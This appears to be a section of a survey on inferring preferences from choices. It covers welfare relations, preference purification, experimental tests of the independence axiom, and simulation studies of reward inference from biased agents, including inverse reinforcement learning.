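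*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment that shows how this works. Students who could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, whereas students who had already received the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. If one person behaved in both ways, Bernheim and Rangel's relation would rank the mug above $3 and below $8. It would not rank the mug against $5, because the person sometimes takes the mug and sometimes the money.

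P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a. The person must choose something from the set of all three, but each option has another in the set that rules out choosing it. P* need not be transitive, but because it has no cycles, every finite menu contains an option that no other option beats. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks more pairs of options than any other relation that never places an available option above a chosen one.

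If every menu can occur under every ancillary condition, and the choices under each condition maximise some utility function, then x P* y exactly when all these functions rank x above y. The observer again has a set of utility functions that must agree before it can rank one option above another, here with one function for each ancillary condition.

P* does not require independence or any similar condition. No lottery appears in both of Allais's problems, so the usual two choices do not conflict and P* includes both preferences. The linear core is stricter and keeps only comparisons that still hold when both lotteries are mixed with a third.

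Bernheim and Rangel admit that their method cannot resolve some conflicts between choices. A week ahead, a gym-goer chooses exercising over going home, but when the time comes, chooses going home. One observer might trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while another might trust the later one because the person feels the downsides of exercising only then. "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy," they write. Asking the gym-goer which choice to trust doesn't resolve it either, because the answer is another choice made either in advance or in the moment.

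Bernheim and Rangel do allow an observer to ignore a choice if evidence from outside the person's choices, such as a test of their knowledge, shows that they misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and are hit by cars coming from the right. They misjudged their options rather than choosing to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call such a choice a mistake if the person's better-informed choices contradict it. This is also a normative assumption, but a modest one, because it lets the observer correct only people's beliefs about their options, not their preferences.

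### Purified preferences

Many behavioural economists treat departures from rational choice as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues describe a 2001 version by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, which applies directly to agents that violate independence. In this version, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey don't fit expected utility. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, which gives a utility function, a weighting function and a measure of how much more weight the patient gives to losses than to gains. The doctor then keeps the utility function, replaces the weighting function with w(p) = p, removes the extra weight on losses and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

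The Marianne who treats a 70 per cent chance as 60 per cent has a utility of 0.6 for pineapple. After purification, a 65 per cent chance of bread is better for her than a pineapple, because 0.65 is more than 0.6, even though she would turn that gamble down.

Infante and colleagues object that nothing shows her weighting function to be an error. People who are told that an outcome has a probability of 1 per cent, and are then asked its probability, will say "1 per cent", so they have no false belief to correct. They only choose *as if* they held one and were otherwise maximising expected utility, and nobody has shown that they reason in that way. On their view, purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without giving a psychological explanation of how that agent reasons.

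In their thought experiment, Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They ask whether the display would still matter if he had unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. It would not if his reasons settled the question in favour of fruit. But he may care about both health and small pleasures without there being any fact about how much of one is worth how much of the other. He could then take whichever caught his eye without breaking any rule of reasoning. This problem is deeper than the one Armstrong and Mindermann raise. They show that an observer can't find the true reward function from behaviour, but Joe may not have a complete reward function at all.

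*‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) responds to Hausman's defence of purification in cases like Joe's. By its account, Hausman argues that if Joe generally worries about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health evidently matters more to him than sweets, and we can establish this without assuming an inner agent. Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but might equally regret the fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. They also object that asking people to choose between two options and asking them to price each can give opposite rankings, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

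Hausman's evidence of regret seems to carry some weight, at least when the regret is lasting and one-sided. But it helps only if the observer assumes that regret reveals errors, and Joe, in Infante and colleagues' example, has regrets in both directions. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence of purification, which distinguishes rational procedures of thought from rational structure (roughly, that a person's attitudes fit together). If purification appeals only to structure, it needn't assume that anyone has a flawless reasoner inside them.

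Infante and colleagues would let the doctor use the corrected utilities only if the doctor treats them as a convenient simplification of messy answers and doesn't claim to have found what the patient really wanted. In Marianne's case, the doctor could still choose the 65 per cent chance of bread, but couldn't justify it by saying that her refusal would have been a mistake.

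## Laboratory tests of the independence axiom and its weaker forms

A method based on a weaker form of independence is reliable only if people satisfy that form. Economists and psychologists have tested full independence since the 1950s. They have tested the weaker axioms far less, and the results so far cast doubt on most of them.

### The common-ratio effect

Besides the problem with the shared prize, Allais's 1953 article contained another, which Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) describe in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* A person might prefer 100 million francs for certain to a 98 per cent chance of 500 million, and yet prefer a 0.98 per cent chance of 500 million to a 1 per cent chance of 100 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with both chances divided by 100, so independence requires the same choice both times. Economists call the switch from the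 safer option to the riskier one the common-ratio effect.

Kahneman and Tversky's version became the standard one and is the usual motivation for negative certainty independence. Of their 95 subjects, 80 per cent chose a sure 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When both chances were divided by four, 65 per cent chose a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. At least 45 per cent must have switched from the safer option to the riskier one (80 + 65 − 100), and at most 20 per cent can have switched the other way. The raw data are lost, so nobody can work out the exact shares.

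The effect is evidence against full independence, but it does not help the observer choose a replacement, because negative certainty independence, betweenness and the rank-dependent formula all allow this switch. The opposite switch, from the gamble to the safer option, is more informative because negative certainty independence rules it out.

Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, covering 14,909 pairs of choices. They found the common-ratio effect in 85 designs, no clear effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. They examined Allais's problem with the shared prize separately and found a more even split, with the expected pattern in 38 of 81 designs and the reverse in 16.

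How often the common-ratio effect appears depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the question. In one statistical model, lowering the common ratio from the median of 0.25 to Allais's 0.01 raises the chance of seeing the effect by about 13 percentage points. Presenting the lotteries as simple lists of probabilities instead of compound lotteries raises it by about 21 points. The effect is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the stakes are very large but hypothetical.

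The figure of 85 out of 143 is weak evidence of how often people violate independence in general, because it is a share of designs, and many of those designs are similar. *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty* (Jain and Nielsen, 2024) reports that about a third of the articles in the survey used exactly Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and ratio of prizes.

### Could it all be noise?

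People often answer the same question differently when asked it twice, and this alone can produce a common-ratio effect. Suppose an agent satisfies independence apart from random slips, and values the sure 3,000 at 1 unit of utility more than the gamble. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides this difference by four. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it picks the safer option 73 per cent of the time in the first problem and 56 per cent in the second. It therefore switches from the safer option to the riskier one in 32 per cent of pairs, but makes the opposite switch in only 15 per cent.

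McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, concluded that the existing choice data reveal little about underlying preferences, so they asked participants for valuations instead. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, this would mean finding the sure sum that is exactly as good to a participant as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and then the sum for which a 25 per cent chance is exactly as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Independence implies that the two sums are equal. Among 900 online participants, the researchers found no systematic difference in either direction.

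Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that noise distorts valuations too. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of money, so that it values the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 at a sure 2,560. If its utility for the gamble is equally likely to be 5 units too high or 5 units too low, its average answer is 2,585. The same error has four times the effect in the scaled-down problem, where the average answer is 2,960. The agent then appears to show the common-ratio effect although its preferences satisfy independence. If the errors in the first problem were more than four times as large as those in the scaled-down problem, the bias would run the other way. Comparing the number of people who give a higher sum in the first problem with the number who give a higher sum in the second avoids this bias, but only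 if the errors in the two answers satisfy a rather demanding symmetry condition.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to test whether the *majority* switches. In the example of the noisy agent, slips reduce the safer option's share of choices from 73 to 56 per cent but can't push it below half. By this stricter standard, 41 per cent of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In the choice data that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures are 10 per cent.

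The stricter test still has a weakness when it pools different people. Kahneman and Tversky's exact percentages could arise even if everyone's underlying preferences satisfied independence. For example, 70 per cent might prefer the safer option in both problems, but choose it always in the first and only half the time in the second. The other 30 per cent might prefer the riskier option in both, but choose it two thirds of the time in the first and always in the second. This explanation seems contrived, because the two groups must make their mistakes in different problems. A test that allowed for every such explanation would also be nearly useless. In 10,000 simulated experiments with agents who distort probabilities, Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that such a test rejected expected utility 3 times, compared with 9,727 times for the majority test.

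Repeated choices by the same person are better evidence. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students choose between the lotteries in each of 18 pairs 11 times, and timed every choice. People tend to choose faster when they like one option much more than the other. The researchers therefore infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y, and for some limit more often. If a student picks x eight times and y three times, but the three choices of y were the fastest, the researchers can't infer a preference either way from this rule.

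The rule identified a preference in almost 90 per cent of cases, and the common-ratio and Allais patterns appeared often among those preferences. The inference holds for a wide family of utility functions and kinds of noise, so at least some people really do have preferences that violate independence. Because the rule cannot always identify a preference, it gives only a lower bound on how many people have such preferences. It also provides no evidence about lotteries unlike the ones tested.

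A lack of reversals is only weak evidence that an agent satisfies independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid took one agent that distorts probabilities and checked its choices across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It showed the common-ratio effect in only 383, and in all of those the sure sum was between 80 and 120 per cent of the gamble's average payoff. An observer who asks arbitrary questions could easily miss such an agent's violations and then measure its utilities with a method that assumes independence.

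### When people prefer the gamble

Experimenters have usually offered a sure sum that most people prefer to the gamble. This makes negative certainty independence hard to test, because testing it requires people who initially choose the gamble. Jain and Nielsen designed their experiment to produce many choices of both the sure sum and the gamble.

The experimenters used prizes of $10, $20 and $30, and picked 45 lotteries spread evenly across the triangle. Participants chose between one of these lotteries and a sure $20. They also faced three versions of the same choice in which both options were mixed with a sure $10, so that each kept 75, 50 or 25 per cent of its original probabilities and the rest went to $10. At 50 per cent, for example, a 60 per cent chance of $30 with $10 otherwise becomes a 30 per cent chance of $30 with $10 otherwise, and the sure $20 becomes an even chance of $20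 or $10. Each person answered 68 questions in random order, and the experimenters paid out on one of them.

People violated independence in 25 per cent of comparisons between an original choice and a mixed one. They reversed themselves 39 per cent of the time after choosing the lottery, but only 15 per cent of the time after choosing the sure $20. The table gives these rates and those from three further versions of the experiment.

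| Version | Participants | Reversals after choosing the sure sum | Reversals after choosing the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, mixed with a sure $10 | 118 | 15% | 39% |
| Laboratory, mixed with an equal chance of each prize | 147 | 14% | 37% |
| Online, prizes of $0, $10 and $20 | 126 | 19% | 33% |
| Online repeat of the first version | 95 | 29% | 24% |

The top row is the reverse of what negative certainty independence allows.

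Noise could account for part of the gap. Suppose someone always prefers the sure $20 but picks the wrong option one time in five. Their next choice will reverse a correct choice 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 80 per cent of the time. Random slips would therefore give a mostly cautious group a higher rate of reversal after choosing the lottery. But they would produce equally many reversals in each direction, because a reversal requires exactly one slip, which is as likely to occur on the first choice as on the second. In the experiment, however, two thirds of all reversals started from the lottery.

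Slips that become more frequent as the options get closer in value could still upset this balance if people's preferences for the lottery were weaker than their preferences for the sure sum. Jain and Nielsen checked this by comparing questions with equally large majorities, such as one where 70 per cent chose the lottery and another where 70 per cent chose the sure $20. Reversals were still more common when the majority chose the lottery. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it, because the size of a majority is only an indirect measure of how strongly each person felt.

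In the online repeat, which is harder to dismiss, people reversed choices of certainty slightly more often than choices of risk. Jain and Nielsen suggest that online participants make noisier decisions. They may be right, but the other online version gave the original pattern. The safest reading is that negative certainty independence often fails for these participants in a large part of the triangle. The experiment doesn't support the opposite axiom, under which only choices of risk may be reversed, because mixing also reversed some choices of certainty in every version.

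An observer who tries to recover a cautious agent's set of utility functions learns only from the choices in which the agent takes a lottery over a sure sum. In the laboratory, subjects reversed these choices most often after mixing, so the observer would be ruling out utility functions based on the least stable choices.

### Near certainty and far from it

Allais thought that people would maximise expected utility as long as no option was close to certain. If so, an observer could keep the full independence axiom by not asking about such options. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found support for this. In their experiment, expected utility did well away from certainty and failed near it for about 40 per cent of subjects. They also strongly rejected the probability weighting of prospect theory, which counts against methods that rely on a weighting function.

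Jain and Nielsen's results, however, suggest that certainty explains only some violations of independence. They also asked participants to choose between each of the same lotteries and one that gave $20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise $10 or $30 with equal chances. Replacing the sure $20 with this lottery lowered the rate of violation only from 25 to 22 per cent. They then looked at all four versions of each question together. If certainty were the only cause, a person's three mixed choices would agree with one another and only the choice involving a sure $20 would differ. This was true of 24 per cent of the sets of four choices that violated independence. In the rest, the mixed choices disagreed among themselves.

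Some of that disagreement must be noise, and the experiments used different kinds of question and different lotteries, so the disagreement doesn't refute Allais's idea outright. But avoiding sure things seems at best a partial remedy.

### Mixtures that beat both of their parts

Betweenness rules out any liking or dislike for mixtures. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested this together with the two Allais problems, using three linked choices:

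- a sure $27, or a 90 per cent chance of $35;
- a sure $27, or a 90 per cent chance of $27 with a 9 per cent chance of $35;
- a 10 per cent chance of $27, or a 9 per cent chance of $35.

The first and third choices form a common-ratio problem, and the second and third form an Allais problem with a shared prize. The gamble in the second choice is a mixture of the two options in the first, with 90 per cent of the weight on the sure sum, so comparing the first two choices shows whether people like mixtures.

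The researchers tested 20 combinations of probabilities and mixing weights with 2,102 people recruited online. They relied mainly on valuations, and the participants' choices gave the same general picture. When the numbers were close to the classic ones, they found the classic effects. Across much of the remaining range, they found a modest common-ratio effect, a pronounced *reverse* of the Allais pattern, and a robust preference for mixtures. No leading alternative to expected utility predicts this combination, and most predict that people dislike mixtures or are indifferent to them.

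This preference for mixtures violates both negative certainty independence and betweenness. Under either axiom, the indifference curve through a sure sum is straight, so a mixture of $27 and an equally good gamble can't be better than the $27 or the gamble alone.

These averages conceal a lot of variety. The most common individual pattern matched the average one but made up only 15 per cent of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflects real differences between people and that the rest is noise. An observer who assumed one weak axiom for everybody would therefore be wrong about many people. The experiment also tested only mixtures of a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, so people may respond differently to other mixtures.

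Weak axioms for unknown probabilities also conflict with experimental results. Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A weaker form lets the proportion affect the ranking, but not the choice of sure outcome. König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann tested both in *A test of (weak) certainty independence* (2023) and found that participants' attitude to uncertainty depended on the chances of winning, in a way that conflicts with both axioms. This is a problem for models built on such axioms, like the earlier one with two sets of beliefs, but it isn't evidence about lotteries with known odds.

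### Problems with the other axioms

An Allais experiment can't detect violations of transitivity or stochastic dominance, which most alternatives to expected utility keep. The two choices are from separate pairs of lotteries, so they can't form a cycle, and in the usual problems neither option in a pair is stochastically better than the other. So when someone's choices don't fit expected utility, researchers attribute this to a violation of independence by default.

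Dembo and colleagues avoided this by testing all the axioms on the same people, using the three-asset budgets described in the section on finite choice data. Most participants' departures from independence were statistically significant, but minor compared with their departures from a consistent ranking, from preferring stochastically better lotteries, or from both.

If that holds generally, replacing independence with something weaker fixes the smaller of two problems. Some caution is warranted, because dividing a budget among three assets is harder than choosing between two lotteries, and people may make inconsistent purchases that they would never make in an easier task. The observer faces the same trade-off, since budget choices carry more information than simple choices partly because they are harder to make.

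### Are the violations mistakes?

If people would take back a choice that violates independence, an observer could treat it as an error and keep the simpler theory. Preference purification assumes that such choices are errors. In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tried to test this by letting people judge their own choices. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) describe and partly repeat the experiment, and reanalyse its data.

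Participants first saw six axioms in the form of simple graphical rules and said whether they wanted their choices to follow each one. They also saw six control rules, each the opposite of an axiom, to check whether people would accept any rule they were shown. The experimenters might later use a rule that someone selected to make a decision for them, so the answers had consequences. Participants then chose between lotteries. Finally, the experimenters pointed out any conflict between a person's choices and the rules they had selected. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

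In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, the 110 participants selected the axioms 85 per cent of the time and the control rules 10 per cent of the time. Selecting an axiom didn't make people more likely to obey it. But when they resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed their choices in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

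That conclusion pools six axioms. Bayle and colleagues point out that the experiment tested some of them with four lottery questions and one with a single question, so the pooled figures gave the axioms unequal weight. The original analysis also treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. When the reanalysis corrected for this and took each axiom separately, people revised their choices more for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite its name, the latter is a different axiom from independence. It requires that someone who picks A when only A and B are available not pick B when C is added.

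The evidence on the independence axiom itself points the other way. In the laboratory, 83 per cent of participants wanted to follow it and 14 per cent wanted to follow its opposite. In a larger online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, the figures were 75 and 25 per cent. When the online participants learned that they had broken a rule they had selected, they changed 31 per cent of the conflicting choices to comply with it, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. The appeal of independence therefore doesn't seem to explain the revisions.

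Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people. It tested only the irrelevant-alternatives axiom, so it provides no evidence about the independence axiom. Participants who broke a rule they had selected revised, on average, 21 per cent of their violations when the rule was the irrelevant-alternatives axiom and 7 per cent when it was the opposite. The difference confirms that people regard some violations of this axiom as mistakes, although the effect was smaller than in the laboratory.

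Experiments also suggest that people stand by choices that violate independence. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants explicit arguments for independence and found that the violations persisted. Humphrey and Kruse obtained the same result in two larger studies published in 2024 and 2025. Bayle and colleagues take these results to mean that people reject independence as a standard for their choices. Alternatively, they suggest, people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out, because independence involves compound lotteries.

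The second explanation fits the experiment better. At least three quarters of participants asked to have the rule applied to their own choices, which people who reject a rule don't usually do. But they may have approved of a simple diagram without seeing what it would require of them. The failure to find a difference in the laboratory is also weak evidence, because only about 15 of the 110 participants selected the opposite of independence, and even fewer can have gone on to break it. An observer can't tell from either experiment whether a person who leaves a violation uncorrected endorses it, hasn't understood it or has lost interest.

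*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to look for errors in risky choices besides asking people to reconsider. The first is to look for specific misconceptions about the options, the second is to ask people how confident they are, and the third is to check whether the same pattern of choice appears in a related task where it is objectively a bad idea. The methods identified different choices as mistaken and had conflicting implications about which attitudes to risk are legitimate. An observer who corrects people's errors before inferring their preferences can therefore infer different preferences from the same choices, depending on the method used to identify the errors.

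## Tests in which the true preferences are known

Different ways of finding people's mistakes lead to different conclusions about their preferences, and with real people, researchers can't check which conclusion is right. Asking them doesn't settle it because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality*, researchers would have to assume that the answers are free of the biases they want to study.

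In a simulation, the true preferences are known because a programmer writes the agent with a particular reward function and a particular bias. The programmer records what the agent does, gives the record to an inference algorithm, and compares the inferred reward function with the true one. Experiments with people come closest to this when the researchers assign the goal, for example by telling players where to land a spacecraft.

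The programmer also chooses the bias, and usually tells the algorithm which biases to consider. So a success shows that the algorithm can infer the true preferences when the true bias is among those it considers. Simulations can't refute the impossibility proofs, which are about an observer who has no such set of biases to choose from.

### Biases that help the observer

Chan and colleagues built eight kinds of biased agent, each by changing one part of the calculation that an optimal agent uses to plan. Some agents look only a few steps ahead, some misjudge probabilities, and one cares about the best moment of an experience instead of the total. The researchers put the agents in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. There were 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the agent's exact bias, watched up to 30 steps at a time, and used Bayes' rule to calculate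 the probability of each reward function.

The measure of error was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer certain of the true function scores 0, and one that spreads its belief evenly over 64 functions scores 4.16.

Surprisingly, with 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight biases led to better inferences about the agent's preferences than optimal behaviour did, at least at some strength. In one grid, for example, an optimal agent always walks around a hole to reach a large prize, whether a smaller prize nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth anything, so its behaviour reveals that prize's value.

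The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The last two columns come from a second algorithm, which produces a single best estimate of the reward.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true reward (1 is perfect) | Normalised return from using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
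| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four reward functions gives a log loss of 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, which merged into traffic in much the same way under all four. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed. An observer gets a log loss of 0.82 when behaviour separates one reward function from the other three, and about 0.69 when it splits the four into pairs. The size of the error also depends on the measure. The estimate in the bottom row does not closely resemble the true reward, but a car that optimised it would do fairly well.

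In the random environments, the most informative agent was an optimist. It multiplies the probability of each result by exp(ωx), where x is the result's value, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. It therefore values a lottery at

Σ pᵢexp(ωxᵢ)xᵢ / Σ pᵢexp(ωxᵢ).

An optimist with ω = 1 values a coin flip between 1 and 0 at 0.73. Chan and colleagues don't discuss the axioms, but this formula is a case of Chew's weighted utility, so at any single step the optimist satisfies betweenness and violates independence. Violating independence doesn't necessarily make an agent's preferences harder to infer, as long as the observer knows the formula.

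### The cost of a wrong model

The observer usually doesn't know how the agent departs from rationality. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every agent as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences became so poor that it could be better to ignore the behaviour. This can happen because a wrong model makes the observer confident in the wrong answer. An observer who gives the true reward function a probability of 0.1 per cent has a log loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for one who ignores the behaviour. In the grid, a short-sighted agent takes the small prize because it can't see the large one, and the Boltzmann observer concludes that the small prize is worth almost as much as the large one.

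An observer with a roughly correct model of the bias often inferred the agent's preferences much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true of observers who knew the kind of bias but not its strength, and of observers who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a limited planning horizon.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how reward inference is affected when the observer's model of the agent is only slightly wrong. They measured model error as the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities and those the observer assumes, and inference error as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

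One theorem shows that if actions are continuous, then for any set of observed actions there is an agent arbitrarily close to the observer's model whose true reward is more than half the largest possible squared distance from the inferred one. The proof adds very narrow spikes to the agent's action probabilities at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. These spikes hardly affect the agent's overall behaviour but completely change which reward makes the data likely, though real people have no reason to behave like this.

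Hong and colleagues then prove that, under a further condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

so a better model guarantees a smaller bound on the error. The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make the agent switch from chocolate to vanilla. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this, though the paper includes a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

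This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a tiny mistake about the discount factor can ruin the inference, because their theorem relies on reward functions that behaviour can't distinguish, and Hong and colleagues assume that there are none. The guarantee can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, Hong and colleagues' formula for myopic agents guarantees only that the divergence is at most 3.6. An observer who thinks both actions are equally likely, when the agent always takes the same one, has a divergence of just 0.7.

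The simulations are more reassuring than the formula. In three small grids, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous path to a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Some agents underestimated the danger and others were myopic. In a version of the game *Lunar Lander*, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the observer's model of the agent, and small modelling errors never led to terrible inferences.

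Ten people also played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were expert pilots would infer the wrong location for the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used it as the agent. The observer's model was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal pilot, and the inferences improved as the program's share increased. This test is somewhat lenient, because each "better" model contained more of the agent itself, whereas someone who tries to refine a model of real people may make it less accurate.

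### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid assuming a particular bias. They simulated six types of agent, each with and without noise. These were an optimal agent, a myopic agent, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, and two agents that were respectively overconfident and underconfident about where their moves would take them. The 12 agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties.

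A neural network served as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into a policy. In one version, the researchers trained the network to imitate the agent on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. They then froze it and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the agent's behaviour on 1,000 other tasks. In another version, they knew none of the rewards. They first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

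To measure success, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and calculated how much of the maximum true reward the plan would earn. These are averages over the agents:

| Method | Six noise-free agents | Six noisy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Bias learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
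| Bias and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 87% | 86% |
| Bias and rewards learned together, without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias did about as well as the better of the two standard assumptions, and the observer didn't have to know which one was better. For noise-free agents, it did no better than assuming optimality. It is easy to score well on this measure here, because an agent that ends up on the best square reveals where that square is, even if it planned the route badly.

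For the noise-free agents, an exact planner did better than the neural network that learned the bias, even though the planner's assumption was wrong. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, but this isn't true for most of the noisy agents. Better networks would also reduce this inaccuracy.

The fifth row illustrates the impossibility proofs. When the algorithm did not start from optimal planning, it recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted behaviour best. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 per cent of moves in new grids. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it recovered 98 per cent of the reward. An observer who checked only the predictions would have picked the wrong method. The method in the fourth row recovered more of the reward than the one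 in the fifth because it assumed that the agent is close to optimal.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specified the possible biases in advance. Their algorithm uses the agent's actions to calculate the probability of every combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise within set limits. In one example, an agent looking for lunch goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. An algorithm that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Theirs gives a 59 per cent probability that the agent prefers the cafe, because the agent took a long detour on the way there that would make sense as an attempt to avoid a doughnut shop.

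The agent had no true preference to check against, so the researchers asked 50 people, and 54 per cent of them chose the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is hard to distinguish from an even split. Even perfect agreement would show only that the algorithm's assumptions about temptation match people's. In a further experiment, which left open what the agent knew, people explained its visit to the farther of two doughnut shops less often by temptation than by other reasons, such as that it didn't know the nearer one was open or that it liked the farther one's doughnuts more. The algorithm also ranked these explanations above temptation.

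### Decisions under uncertainty

An observer can learn more about an agent's preferences when the agent is unsure of the facts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove this for choices between two actions. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. The doctor should treat exactly when q ≥ c.

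If every diagnosis is certain, all doctors act alike and c could be anything between 0 and 1. If some cases are doubtful, the observer can look for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. To find c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to watch

log(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions, where d is the density of patients with probabilities near c. If patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then d = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738.

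The doctor can be suboptimal, for example by using only blood pressure and heart rate, as long as they use those measurements as well as possible. An observer who knows this can calculate the probabilities from the same two measurements, and the same formula holds. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, c is still identifiable under an extra smoothness condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε².

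Laidlaw and Russell show that if we assume only that the doctor comes close to the lowest possible expected cost, c is not identified even with unlimited data, though the observer may still learn a good deal about it. Suppose patients are spread evenly over q and the doctor treats those with q of at least 0.3. This threshold raises the expected cost above the minimum by (0.3 − c)²/2. An observer who knows only that the doctor is within 0.005 of the optimum, which is about 5 per cent of the total cost, can conclude that c is between 0.2 and 0.4.

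These are theorems, not experiments, and they assume that the doctor maximises expected utility. Suppose instead that the doctor gives a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack a weight of 0.2, and the 90 per cent chance of no heart attack a weight of 0.8. With c = 0.2, the doctor starts treating at a risk of 10 per cent, and the observer infers that c = 0.1. The observer thinks the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor considers it only four times as bad.

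### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Some recent methods keep the whole identified set instead of choosing a model of the agent's mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes several imperfect demonstrators, finds the reward functions that fit each one's level of suboptimality, and keeps those that fit them all. Adding a demonstrator can narrow the set. Suppose a second doctor has the same preferences and margin of error as the first, but starts treating at q = 0.45. Then c must be between 0.35 and 0.55, and since the first doctor's range is 0.2 to 0.4, only values from 0.35 to 0.4 fit both. If the second doctor's threshold were 0.6, no value would fit both, and the observer would know that one of the assumptions was false.

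A single person can also be careless in some respects and careful in others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot gets a first set of demonstrations and then a second set aimed at particular features of the task. The method assumes the same reward function for both sets but lets the person's attention to each feature differ between them, whereas the usual method would pool all the demonstrations. With pooling, the robot could mistake early inattention to a feature for a lack of interest in it.

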